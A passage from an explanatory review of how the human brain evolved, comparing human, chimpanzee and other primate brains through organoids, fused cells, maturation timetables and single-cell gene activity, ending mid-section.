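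Hundreds of substitutions could have acted through a much smaller number of genes. The gene NPAS3, which helps control brain development, has 14 HARs, more than any other gene according to Suntsova and Buzdin. Abeykoon and colleagues found two HAQERs linked to each of the genes CHL1 and DPP10. Marenco and colleagues describe a study that mapped the genes HARs contact in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. About 70 per cent of these genes were the same in both species, and only the shared ones were unusually common among genes whose activity changed in the human brain. So HARs seem mostly to have changed the activity of genes they already contacted, rather than gained contact with new ones. It is therefore possible that many changes were needed in the DNA but relatively few in how the brain develops.

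## Growing human and ape brain tissue from stem cells

To find out whether many DNA changes acted through a few changes in development, researchers need to compare how human and ape brains grow. Fetal ape tissue is almost never available, so they use organoids instead.

### From a blood sample to brain tissue

Ape brain tissue can be grown from blood, which is easy to get. Mora-Bermúdez, Badsha and colleagues (2016), in *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors*, used blood that vets had drawn from a chimpanzee and an orangutan at Leipzig Zoo during medical care. They reprogrammed white blood cells into stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In a suitable nutrient solution, clumps of these stem cells turn into neural tissue and form small buds, each with a wall of progenitors around a fluid-filled space. The progenitors then produce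 intermediate progenitors, outer radial glia and neurons in much the same order as in a fetal brain.

Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues measured gene activity in 344 cells from seven chimpanzee organoids. Of these, 178 resembled cortex, and the rest resembled other brain regions or tissue outside the brain. The team compared the 178 cortex-like cells with 207 cells from human organoids and 220 from human fetal cortex. The cells differed mainly in how far they had progressed from progenitor to neuron, more than in species or in whether they came from an organoid or fetal tissue. Organoids are therefore a reasonable model of the early steps of cortical development, and those steps are very similar in the two species.

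### The shape of the first progenitors

The clearest difference between human and ape organoids appears before any neurons form. For *An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain*, Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues (2021) grew human, gorilla and chimpanzee organoids with nearly the same procedure. By day 10, the human organoids covered about twice the area of the others in photographs (0.17 square millimetres against 0.08).

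The difference began with the neuroepithelial cells, which double in number before neuron production starts. As these wide, column-shaped cells turn into radial glia, the end touching the fluid narrows. This takes hours in mice but several days in apes. On day 5, that end had an area of 8.5 to 9.4 square micrometres in human cells and 3.6 to 4.5 in gorilla and chimpanzee cells. Human cells reached the shape gorilla cells had on day 5 around day 8, and by day 10 the cells of the two species looked alike.

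Human cells also divided faster during this period, about every 18.8 hours compared with 22.1 in gorillas. The team's growth model predicts that this would give humans 1.9 times as many progenitors and, eventually, neurons. If every division doubled the pool, a difference of that size would take about five days to develop. The prediction is close to what is seen in adults, where humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes.

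To find what controls the delay, Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues measured gene activity in about 9,000 human and gorilla organoids at seven ages. Eight transcription factors linked to cell shape differed in the timing of their activity between the two species. The team focused on ZEB2, which was already known to loosen the attachments between cells. ZEB2 activity peaked on day 5 in gorilla organoids and on day 10 in human ones.

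Human organoids with only one working copy of ZEB2 formed larger buds, and switching on an extra copy made them smaller again. Switching ZEB2 on early in otherwise normal human organoids reduced their average area on day 10 from 0.20 to 0.13 square millimetres. Gorilla organoids averaged 0.09, so changing the timing of one gene removed almost two-thirds of the difference in area.

The reverse experiment is less convincing. When the team treated gorilla organoids with BMP4, a protein that acts on signalling linked to ZEB2, the cell ends widened from 2.7 to 4.1 square micrometres. That is still well below the human figure of about 9, and untreated cells from the same gorilla line had measured 4.5 in another of the team's experiments.

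These experiments also don't identify the DNA change that delays ZEB2. The gene has several HARs, but the delay could come from a change in another gene that regulates it, or from many small changes. People born with only one working copy of ZEB2 have Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which involves various defects in brain development. Because a general reduction in ZEB2 is harmful, evolution probably changed its timing in early progenitors without reducing it everywhere.

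### How progenitors divide later on

Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues filmed apical progenitors dividing in 30-day organoids. Metaphase, the stage when the chromosomes line up in the middle of the cell before separating, lasted 40 to 60 per cent longer in human cells than in chimpanzee cells, a difference of about five minutes. Stem cells and white blood cells showed no such difference, so the longer metaphase may be specific to neural progenitors. Cells from one orangutan organoid resembled the chimpanzee ones, which suggests that the change happened in the human lineage. By day 52 the difference between human and chimpanzee cells was no longer statistically significant.

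Five minutes is far too short to affect the number of divisions, but it may indicate what a cell is about to produce. In mice, progenitors that make more progenitors spend longer in metaphase and the stage just before it than those about to make neurons. Chimpanzee organoids on days 52 to 54 also had nearly twice the human share of one type of progenitor that goes on to make neurons. Both results suggest that human progenitors keep multiplying for longer. However, the team did not alter the length of metaphase, so the difference in length may be a side effect of some other difference.

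Human progenitor cells do not consistently divide faster than those of other apes. In organoids around day 52, human apical progenitors took 46.5 hours per cell cycle and chimpanzee ones took 43.8. In Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues' much younger organoids, human cells cycled faster than gorilla cells. Both results could be right, because the two teams studied different stages and different apes.

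The differences between humans and monkeys are larger. *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development* followed 21 human and 22 macaque progenitors and their descendants for a week from day 38. In humans, 56 per cent of divisions produced two progenitors, compared with 29 per cent in macaques. Another 21 per cent of human divisions produced two cells that had stopped dividing, compared with 44 per cent in macaques. Progenitors kept multiplying while also making neurons for about 30 days in humans and 15 in macaques.

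The same researchers grew chimpanzee cells but did not measure how many descendants each progenitor had. Chimpanzee cultures switched from deep-layer to upper-layer neurons 40 to 50 days after the first neurons appeared, just as human cultures did, while macaque cultures switched after less than 20 days. These results may explain why a human cortex is larger than a macaque's, but they provide little information about how humans differ from chimpanzees.

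*Coordinated neural progenitor adaptations contribute to primate neocortical downscaling* compares organoids from three human and three marmoset cell lines. The marmoset organoids were smaller and developed slightly faster at first. But the length of neuron production does not determine the size of the cortex, even among monkeys. Macaques have a pregnancy and a period of neuron production about as long as the marmoset's, yet their cortex is large and folded.

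### How fast neurons mature

In 2019, Sabina Kanton and colleagues compared gene activity in single cells from human, chimpanzee and macaque organoids. Cortical neurons were more mature in chimpanzee and macaque organoids than in human ones of the same age, according to the Max Planck Society's *How human brain development diverged from great apes*. Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues found a similar difference in gorilla organoids, where the activity of genes for synapses rose more steeply by day 25 than in human ones.

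In electrical recordings from *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development*, however, human and chimpanzee neurons developed the ability to fire signals at a similar pace up to day 70, and both lagged behind macaque neurons. Genes for synapses may become active earlier in chimpanzees without noticeably affecting firing at this age, or the recordings may have included too few cell lines to detect a small difference.

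A difference in pace would also complicate every comparison at a fixed age. If chimpanzee organoids are a week ahead of human ones, genes that become more active as neurons mature will be more active in them on any given day, so one change in timing could look like hundreds of separate changes in gene activity. Schütze and colleagues checked for this by comparing their organoids at several ages, and argue that the species are closely synchronised between about one and three months.

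### How many genes differ in activity

Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues found 580 genes that differed in activity between human and chimpanzee apical progenitors, and 593 that differed between human and chimpanzee neurons. About half were more active in humans and half in chimpanzees. Only 6 per cent of the genes characteristic of human progenitors or neurons differed between the species. The two lineages had gained similar numbers of such genes since they split, so many of the differences probably arose in the chimpanzee lineage.

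Schütze and colleagues used a different method and a stricter threshold to find the 939 genes in outer radial glia, so their count is not directly comparable with these totals. They tested two of the genes, FAM107A and CNGA3, in human organoids and found that both contribute to the cells' complex shape. It is unclear how much this shape affects the number of neurons.

### Fused human-chimpanzee cells

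A gene can be more active in human cells than in chimpanzee cells for two reasons. The DNA near the gene may have changed (a *cis* difference), or the cell may contain different amounts of the proteins that regulate the gene (a *trans* difference). To separate the two, researchers fuse a human stem cell with a chimpanzee one. The fused cell keeps both genomes in one nucleus, so the human and chimpanzee copies of each gene are exposed to the same regulatory proteins. If the copies still differ in activity, the cause must be a difference in the nearby DNA.

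Suppose a gene is twice as active in human cells as in chimpanzee cells. If the human copy is twice as active as the chimpanzee copy in fused cells, the whole difference is *cis*. If the two copies are equally active, it is all *trans*. If the human copy is 1.4 times as active, each cause accounts for about half, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2. *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* points out that fusion also removes a common source of error, because both genomes are in the same culture and small differences in handling affect them equally.

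*The relationship between regulatory changes in cis and trans* reports gene activity in 65,247 fused cells that had developed into 86 types. The human and chimpanzee copies of 13,842 genes differed in activity in at least one type. Some of these must be false positives, because testing more cell types produces more chance differences. Many of the real differences may be too small to matter. Even so, changes in nearby DNA (*cis* changes) appear to have altered the activity of most genes somewhere in the body.

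*Cell-type-specific cis-regulatory divergence in gene expression and chromatin accessibility* (Wang, Starr and Fraser, 2024) suggests that *cis* changes confined to one cell type may be more useful to evolution than *trans* changes, which may disturb many genes at once. But a *cis* change in a gene that regulates others can also have wide effects. *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, a preprint by Song, Carter and colleagues (2025), reports *cis* changes affecting TNIK, FOSL2 and MAZ in neural progenitors, with widespread *trans* effects on genes involved in making neurons. In excitatory neurons, a *cis* change affecting POU3F2 influenced synapse genes and how the cells fired.

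Fused cells may also help researchers find the DNA behind differences between the two species. Geneticists usually locate the cause of a trait by crossing animals that differ in it, which is impossible with humans and chimpanzees. In *Genetic studies of human–chimpanzee divergence using stem cell fusions*, Song, Grant and colleagues (2021) used fused cell lines to trace differences in gene activity to particular chromosome regions. They suggest that the method could work for other cell traits.

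### What organoids leave out

Organoids have no blood supply, so cells deep inside them run short of oxygen and nutrients and show signs of stress. If human and chimpanzee cells tolerate this differently, researchers could mistake the effect of stress for a species difference in brain development.

Organoids from the same species also vary a lot. On day 10, organoids from Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues' two gorilla lines differed in average area by about a quarter. Organoids from a human line were about 20 per cent larger in one set of experiments than in another, although the second set used an edited version of the line. This much variation would make it hard to detect a 6 per cent effect, like the one HARE5 had on the mouse cortex.

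The chimpanzee cells in these studies come from few animals. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues had two chimpanzee lines, and Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues had one, which they moved to the neural stage two days early because it developed faster. Even a much larger project, with 56 organoids, had only eight chimpanzee donors. When Kanton and colleagues' results appeared, Paola Arlotta, a Harvard neurobiologist who was not involved, told Science News that "it's still early days in the organoid world" (*Organoids offer clues to how brains are made in humans and chimpanzees*, 2019).

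Human fetal tissue can be used to check the organoid results, but only for the human side of the comparison with chimpanzees. Metaphase was as long in human fetal cortex at 11 to 13 weeks as in human organoids. The time between the appearance of deep-layer and upper-layer neurons in culture also matches the interval in embryos, about 45 days in humans and 19 in macaques. Schütze and colleagues found that the genes that distinguish human from chimpanzee outer radial glia had similar activity in human organoids and human fetal cells. The evidence for the early change in cell shape comes from organoids, although the change fits the unchanged layer proportions of the adult human cortex.

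Eight-week organoids correspond roughly to the brain of a fetus at 13 or 14 weeks, long before most synapses form. They cannot show how a brain learns, or whether a larger brain learns better.

### Thousands of differing genes, a handful of successful edits

Thousands of genes differ in activity between human and chimpanzee organoids, but researchers have shown in only a few cases that changing a single gene or enhancer makes one species' organoids more like the other's. These cases include changing when ZEB2 is active, adding or blocking ARHGAP11B, and swapping the human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5 or HAR1984. We can't infer much from either number about how many changes mattered for cognition.

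Many genes differ in activity partly because the genomes differ at so many places. There are 35 million single-letter differences and about 20,000 genes, or about 1,750 differences per gene, so most genes would probably differ slightly in activity even if nearly all the changes were neutral. Each *cis* difference requires at least one nearby DNA change, though one change can affect several neighbouring genes. Thousands of DNA changes therefore probably altered gene activity, but it does not follow that thousands affected the brain's abilities.

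The number of successful edits is small partly because each takes months of work, and researchers start with the genes they expect to matter most. Experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues favour the view that many small differences add up, since nearly everything they measured was similar in the two species. The ZEB2 result instead suggests that a single gene can have a large effect, because the timing of its activity accounted for much of the early difference in size. If the early doubling of progenitors carried through to adulthood, it would explain the extra human neurons by itself and leave little for ARHGAP11B or HARE5 to add. A fairer test would be to edit a random sample of the differing genes in the same organoids and count how many edits have a measurable effect.

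## Slower maturation of the human cortex

Organoids resemble the cortex of a fetus, but the human cortex keeps changing for about thirty years after birth. To compare this later development between species, researchers mostly examine the brains of people and animals that died at different ages. Some of these changes take much longer in humans. Neoteny is slowed development that makes juvenile features last longer, and some biologists have used it since the nineteenth century to explain how humans differ from other apes.

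### When synapses form and disappear

Many of the cortex's synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's input fibres, so researchers can estimate the number of synapses by counting spines. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted spines in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and self-control. Their samples came from people who had died at ages from newborn to 91. Spine density peaked in childhood at two to three times the adult level, then fell slowly and reached the adult level only at about 30. Biologists' earlier view that this pruning ended in adolescence rested mainly on a study that included only one brain from a person aged between 15 and 32.

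Chimpanzee synapses also form slowly. *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex* (Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues, 2014) reports that synapse density in 18 chimpanzee brains, stained for a synapse protein, peaked between the ages of three and five and came close to the adult level at about ten. The peak comes at about three months in macaques and about five years in humans. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that slow synapse formation evolved before humans and chimpanzees split.

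Evidence from gene activity conflicts with this. Liu, Somel and colleagues (2012) found in *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques* that a large group of synapse genes was most active in the prefrontal cortex at about age five in humans, but before the first birthday in chimpanzees and macaques. However, they had only three chimpanzee brains between age one and adulthood, as Bianchi and colleagues pointed out, and gene activity is an indirect measure of synapse number. The later chimpanzee peak is therefore more likely to be right, although the prefrontal part of that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

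The age at which chimpanzees finish pruning is even less certain. Bianchi and colleagues grouped every animal older than 11 with the adults, so they could have missed slow pruning in the teens or twenties. Earlier studies of humans missed slow pruning at those ages for a similar reason.

### Myelin

Myelin is a fatty sheath around a neuron's output fibre that makes signals travel faster. *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution* (Miller, Duka and colleagues, 2012) measured the density of myelinated fibres in four cortical regions of 24 human and 20 chimpanzee brains. Human infants had less than 2 per cent of the adult density and chimpanzee infants about 20 per cent. By adolescence, humans had reached about 60 per cent and chimpanzees 96 per cent. Human density was significantly higher after age 28 than between ages 11 and 23.

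These percentages are less exact than they look because the infant group included chimpanzees up to two years old but humans only up to one, and because the team used different stains for the two species. When the team tried both stains on ten chimpanzee samples, the results agreed only moderately well. Neither problem could easily account for the gap between the species in adolescence.

Brain scans of living people and macaques also support a long human timetable. A 2025 study, *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy*, used an MRI signal that researchers treat as a rough measure of myelin. In both species, sensory and movement areas matured before the areas that combine information from several sources, but maturation took much longer in humans and continued well into adulthood.

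| | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn brain as a share of adult size | 27% | 36% | about 70% |
| Peak synapse density | about 5 years | 3–5 years | about 3 months |
| Synapse density reaches adult level | about 30 years | about 10 years | end of adolescence |
| Myelinated fibres in infancy, as a share of adult density | under 2% | about 20% | higher than in humans |
| Myelinated fibres in adolescence | about 60% | about 96% | largely complete |
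| Sexual maturity | 13–14 years | 8–9 years | 3.5–4.5 years |

### Why a longer immaturity could matter

Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin proposed in 1976 that neural activity determines which of the young brain's surplus synapses survive. Genes would not have to specify every connection, because experience would select the useful ones. On this view, a brain that prunes until 30 instead of ten can adapt its circuits to language, schooling and work, and not only to childhood. *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* notes that these neurons are most changeable while they have excess synapses.

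Chimpanzee behaviour fits this idea. Young chimpanzees take at least five years to master tool use, and how well they learn depends partly on their mother's skill and how much time they spend with her. Synapse density in young chimpanzees peaks during the same years. Human children remain dependent for longer and have much more to learn from others.

This is only a correlation, and slow maturation could be a side effect of growing a larger brain or living longer. People improve at planning, self-control and understanding other people's points of view during adolescence, but Miller and colleagues found no comparable data for chimpanzees. The strongest causal evidence comes from SYNGAP1, a gene that slows the maturation of synapses.

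### SRGAP2C and SYNGAP1

SRGAP2C is a human-specific gene that arose two to three million years ago, according to *The Gliocentric Brain*. Its parent gene, SRGAP2A, limits the number of synapses and helps them mature. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that two partial duplications produced SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, which lack two of the parent's three main parts. They keep most of the part through which SRGAP2 proteins pair up, so SRGAP2C can attach to SRGAP2A and disable it.

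*The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) reports that SRGAP2C blocks every known function of its parent gene, SRGAP2A. Neurons then form more synapses, both excitatory and inhibitory, and the synapses take longer to mature. SRGAP2B is less active than SRGAP2C in the human brain and has a weaker effect.

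Mice have only one version of the gene, so researchers can mimic the human change by removing that gene or adding SRGAP2C. Young mice without the gene have denser spines, according to *Molecular mechanisms of synaptogenesis*. Adding SRGAP2C also makes spines denser, and makes them longer and slower to mature. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that mice with SRGAP2C in their cortical neurons were better at learning to tell sensory stimuli apart. One duplicated gene can thus change the number of synapses, how fast they mature and, at least in mice, learning.

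SRGAP2C appears to slow maturation partly through SYNGAP1. The SYNGAP1 protein limits synapse growth and the insertion of receptors that strengthen the synapse. People with only one working copy of the gene often have intellectual disability or autism. Neurons grown from their stem cells mature too early, and so do neurons in rodents with one working copy.

The 2025 review *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* describes SRGAP2A and SYNGAP1 as competitors that set the timing of synapse formation. SRGAP2A reduces the amount of SYNGAP1 at the synapse, which speeds up maturation. SRGAP2C disables SRGAP2A, so more SYNGAP1 accumulates and maturation slows. Researchers tested this in neurons with only one working copy of SYNGAP1, whose synapses mature too quickly, and found that reducing SRGAP2A prevented the early maturation.

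SYNGAP1 already slowed synapse maturation in other mammals, and the duplication strengthened this effect, so slower maturation did not require a new mechanism. The disorders also show that synapses can mature too fast for normal cognition. But they do not show how much slowness helps, because losing a copy of SYNGAP1 also disrupts a synapse's ability to change with experience, which could itself harm learning.

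### Energy supply and gene packaging

Some of the processes that set the pace of a neuron's maturation begin before it has any synapses. In 2023, Ryohei Iwata and colleagues reported that mitochondria are less active in young human neurons than in mouse neurons of the same age. When the team increased mitochondrial activity in human neurons, the cells matured weeks earlier than usual. Reducing it in mouse neurons slowed their maturation.

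In 2024, Gabriele Ciceri and colleagues found that chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around also control how fast human neurons mature. These marks can keep genes inactive. Human progenitors already carry them on genes that mature neurons need, and the neurons inherit the marks and lose them only gradually. When the team briefly blocked the enzymes that maintain the marks while the cells were still progenitors, the resulting neurons matured faster.

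Both studies mainly explain why human neurons mature more slowly than mouse neurons, a much larger difference than the one between humans and chimpanzees. In the organoid recordings, human and chimpanzee neurons matured at a similar pace. Energy supply and gene packaging could still matter for the later human delay, but the human–chimpanzee difference may not be just a smaller version of the human–mouse one.

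Measurements of gene activity also miss some of the regulation that slows maturation. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* reports that the amounts of some synaptic proteins do not follow the activity of their genes, so part of the slowing must happen after the cell copies those genes into RNA.

### Human neurons in mouse brains

Transplants can show whether the surrounding brain sets the pace at which a neuron matures. A mouse cortex matures within weeks, so if the surroundings set the pace, human neurons placed there should mature faster than usual. In 2019, Daniele Linaro and colleagues scattered single human neurons through the cortex of newborn mice. The neurons connected with the mouse brain and eventually responded to what the mouse saw, but the mouse brain did not speed up their development. They took many months to mature, as they would in a human brain.

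*Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells* describes an experiment in which researchers put progenitors from two human and two chimpanzee cell lines into newborn mouse brains and followed the neurons for 19 weeks. That is about the time between the appearance of the first recognisable pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and birth in humans. The human and chimpanzee neurons matured differently in the same surroundings, so some of the difference must come from the cells themselves. With two lines per species, the size of the difference is uncertain.

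Changing one gene within a neuron can alter this pace. *Syngap1 regulates the synaptic drive and membrane excitability of Parvalbumin-positive interneurons* cites a transplant experiment in which synapses formed and matured faster than normal in human neurons with reduced SYNGAP1. In 2024, Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues reduced SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C in transplanted human neurons, and the neurons' synapses also matured much faster. This is stronger evidence than adding SRGAP2C to mice, because it shows that human neurons need the duplicated genes to keep their slow pace.

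### How much of the slowing is real neoteny

Humans reach nearly every stage of life later than chimpanzees, including puberty and death, so a late event in the brain is evidence of a special change only if it comes later than this general slowing would predict. Humans reach sexual maturity at about 1.6 times the chimpanzee age, so multiplying the ages of chimpanzee brain events by 1.6 gives the expected human ages. By this estimate, human synapse density should peak between about five and eight years, and it peaks at about five. Pruning should end at about 16, but it ends at about 30. Myelin should be almost complete between 14 and 18, but humans of that age have well under the adult amount. Bianchi and colleagues give a later age for chimpanzee maturity, 10 to 13 years in females, which would lower the multiplier and make the human delays in pruning and myelination look even larger.

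The early part of the human timetable is therefore roughly as expected for an ape with a longer childhood, but the part after puberty is unusually slow. This assumes that no pruning in chimpanzees after age 11 went undetected.

Liu and colleagues found that the activity of most age-related genes in the human prefrontal cortex was delayed by about as much as the general difference in growth and lifespan would predict. Three groups of genes, including the large synapse group, were delayed by more. These groups did not show the same delay in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

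An earlier study, *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain* (Somel, Franz and colleagues, 2009), examined which genes were delayed and in which lineage the change occurred. Of the 299 genes the team could classify, about 38 per cent were delayed in humans, roughly twice the share in each of the other categories. Another 22 per cent were accelerated in humans, so the delay was not uniform across all genes.

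A second part of the prefrontal cortex also had an excess of delayed genes, but they were mostly different genes. By the same criteria, 114 genes were delayed in the first region and 234 in the second, with only six in both, so the general pattern is more reliable than any claim about a particular gene.

Some parts of brain development are faster in humans than in chimpanzees. The human brain keeps growing at nearly its fetal rate for the first year after birth, and its white matter, largely myelinated fibres beneath the cortex, expands faster than a chimpanzee's in that year. Somel and colleagues attribute the large human brain to this rapid early growth rather than to a longer period of growth.

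Behaviour gives even less support to the idea that human infants are simply slow to develop. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* reports that newborn chimpanzees differed from newborn humans in only one of 25 behavioural traits, muscle tone. Humans start walking at about the age that brain size predicts across mammals. Fine hand movements and social behaviour appear at similar stages in humans and chimpanzees after adjusting for lifespan and age at first reproduction.

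Late development of the prefrontal cortex is not uniquely human either. Bianchi and colleagues found that prefrontal neurons in infant chimpanzees had 44 per cent fewer spines than neurons elsewhere in the cortex, but in adults they had the most. According to *Postnatal Dendritic Growth and Spinogenesis of Layer-V Pyramidal Cells*, the input fibres of prefrontal neurons keep growing from infancy to adulthood in marmosets and macaques as well as humans.

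### One control or several?

If a single control delayed pruning, myelination and the expression of hundreds of genes together, a few DNA changes could have extended the whole period of learning. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* similarly proposes that a few changes in gene regulation lengthened brain development after birth.

A delay in one part of development could plausibly spread to others. Neurons that fire more acquire myelin faster, so neurons that mature slowly would also gain myelin slowly, without any change to the myelin genes. Liu and colleagues found 702 genes with a human-specific pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex, and these fell into five groups. Binding sites for four transcription factors, MEF2A, EGR1, EGR2 and EGR3, were unusually common near genes in the synapse group, and the activity of all four rose and fell with the activity of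 those genes. Fewer than one such match would be expected by chance.

But a match in timing does not show that these factors caused the delay. Neural activity switches MEF2A on, so MEF2A may rise late because the neurons matured late. Liu and colleagues also list SYNGAP1, which slows maturation, among the genes that MEF2A makes more active. A late rise in SYNGAP1 would not obviously make synapses mature more slowly, so it is unclear how this pathway fits with the effect of SRGAP2C.

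The timing of these changes is also evidence against a single control. Human synapses peak at about the age a general slowing would predict, but myelin is already far below the chimpanzee level in infancy. The extra delay in synapse genes does not occur in the cerebellum, and some genes are early rather than delayed. Miller and colleagues measured two proteins involved in making myelin and found that neither followed the prolonged course of human myelination, so the cause of the myelin delay remains unknown.

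A small number of controls could still account for the slower maturation. One might slow the growth of the whole body, SRGAP2C and SRGAP2B might delay the maturation of synapses, and something else might delay myelin. Even then, many small DNA changes could have slowed growth or delayed myelin. SRGAP2C is the clearest known case of a human DNA change that slows the maturation of cortical neurons. It is unknown how much of the delay up to age 30 it explains, and transplants into mice cannot show this because mice live for only two or three years.

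## Cell types and connections in the adult brains

Extra neurons and slower maturation should both affect the adult brain, but researchers can also look for differences that neither explains. If the adult human brain is a larger ape brain with the same cell types and connections, the genetic changes needed were mainly those that enlarged it and prolonged its development. New cell types or connections would probably have required further changes.

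### The scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues from cell counts that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger. According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, she mashes brain tissue in detergent until little but the cell nuclei remains intact, then stains the nuclei with dyes that distinguish neurons from other cells. She counts the nuclei in a small drop and scales the count up to the whole volume.

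In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain mass. A capybara's brain weighs 190 times as much as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons. A human brain also weighs 190 times as much as a marmoset's, but it has 134 times as many neurons, about 86 billion. A rodent with that many neurons would need a 35-kilogram brain. Humans fit the same trend as other primates, so a special human way of packing neurons isn't needed to explain the total.

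Herculano-Houzel also claims that the number of cortical neurons is the main limit on an animal's cognitive ability. Many researchers had relied on the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain weight with the weight expected for its body size. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species and found that absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than this quotient. Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of cortical neurons predicted them about as well as brain volume, and explained why some small-brained birds did well. These are correlations for a single ability, and macaques, which have far fewer neurons than chimpanzees, match them on some social tasks.

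The anthropologist Robert Barton accepts that primates pack neurons more densely than other mammals. He is less sure that neuron numbers rise faster with brain size in primates, because Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of the several hundred primate species.

### Reading gene activity one cell at a time

Neuron counts do not show whether the neurons differ between species. Researchers used to compare gene activity in ground-up tissue, which mixes all cell types. If a human sample contained more glia than a chimpanzee sample, genes typical of glia would look more active in humans even if each cell type had the same gene activity in both species. *Accelerated cell-type-specific regulatory evolution of the human brain* (2024) cites this mixing as one reason earlier studies disagreed.

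Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells or their nuclei. For adult brains, researchers usually take frozen tissue from people and animals that have died, separate the cell nuclei, and attach a different DNA tag to the RNA from each nucleus so that they can trace each sequence back to its source. Software then groups nuclei with similar gene activity into cell types and matches the types across species. The number of types therefore depends partly on how many nuclei the researchers sample and how finely the software divides them.

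### Nearly the same cells in the same proportions

Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, sequenced more than 570,000 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain that humans use to understand language. The samples came from seven humans, seven chimpanzees, four gorillas, three macaques and three marmosets. All five species had the same 57 cell types. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had them in nearly the same proportions and layers. Marmosets differed more, with up to five times as many neurons of three types.

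The software found 151 finer groups of cells in the human tissue and 109 in the chimpanzee tissue. This is weak evidence that humans have more cell types, because the team had taken extra human samples from one layer and the reference genomes varied in quality.

*Molecular and cellular evolution of the primate dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2022) reports similar results from more than 600,000 nuclei from humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. Most cell subtypes occurred in all four species and several in only some, but Lancaster points out that no neuron type was found only in humans.

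One of the main differences the study found is that certain inhibitory neurons in humans make tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to produce the signalling chemical dopamine, while those in the other species make a different signalling molecule. Jorstad and colleagues found that a matching type of neuron in the temporal cortex makes the enzyme in humans, macaques and marmosets, but not in chimpanzees or gorillas. Chimpanzees and gorillas may each have lost this ability, or their common ancestor with humans may have lost it and humans regained it. Either way, the ability did not first appear in humans. These neurons are also very rare, and most of the cortex's dopamine comes from other parts of the brain.

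### The balance of neurons and support cells

Jorstad and colleagues' data cannot show whether humans have more glia per neuron, because the team set the mix at nine neuronal nuclei to one non-neuronal nucleus before sequencing. In the University of California release *It's all about expression*, Tasoff (2025) states that glia make up more than half of human brain cells and a much smaller share in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's method gives roughly equal numbers of neurons and other cells in the whole human brain. In 2006, Chet Sherwood and colleagues compared the prefrontal cortex of 18 primate species and found that the human ratio of glia to neurons was high, but not significantly higher than brain size predicts.

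The mix of glia seems to differ between humans and chimpanzees. In *Molecular features driving cellular complexity of human brain evolution* (2023), Caglayan, Ayhan and colleagues studied the posterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, in four humans, four chimpanzees and four macaques. Humans had a larger share of the precursors of oligodendrocytes, the glia that make myelin, and a smaller share of mature oligodendrocytes. Staining of tissue sections from two humans and three chimpanzees gave the same result, as did data from other cortical areas. The difference did not appear in the caudate nucleus, which lies deep in the brain, or in part of the hippocampus.

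Soojin Yi, who co-led the study, suspects that the extra precursors are related to the slow development and adaptability of human brains. This would fit the late myelination of the human cortex, but the study does not test whether one causes the other.

### Which cells changed fastest

Jorstad and colleagues used the gorilla samples to estimate where change had sped up. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, yet gene activity in chimpanzee neurons was more like that in gorilla neurons than in human neurons. The simplest explanation is that gene activity in neurons changed faster on the human line.

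Glia differ more between species than neurons do, but their overall gene activity did not evolve faster in humans. An average across thousands of genes can hide large changes in a few hundred, however, and more individual genes had activity specific to humans than to chimpanzees or gorillas. In astrocytes, glia that help neurons form and maintain synapses, 1,189 genes had human-specific activity, compared with 787 specific to chimpanzees and 617 to gorillas. In microglia, the brain's immune cells, the counts were 328, 175 and 164.

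Other studies disagree about neurons. Caglayan and colleagues found that most neuron subtypes had changed at similar rates in humans and chimpanzees, though they studied a different region and did not include gorillas. Jorstad and colleagues found the most human-specific genes in deep-layer excitatory neurons. In the preprint *A general principle governing neuronal evolution reveals a human-accelerated neuron type*, Starr and Fraser (2024) instead report fast change in humans in upper-layer excitatory neurons, the most common type. They argue that common neuron types usually change slowly, so this is unexpected. They attribute it to selection on many genes at once, which would favour the many-changes view.

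### How many genes differ

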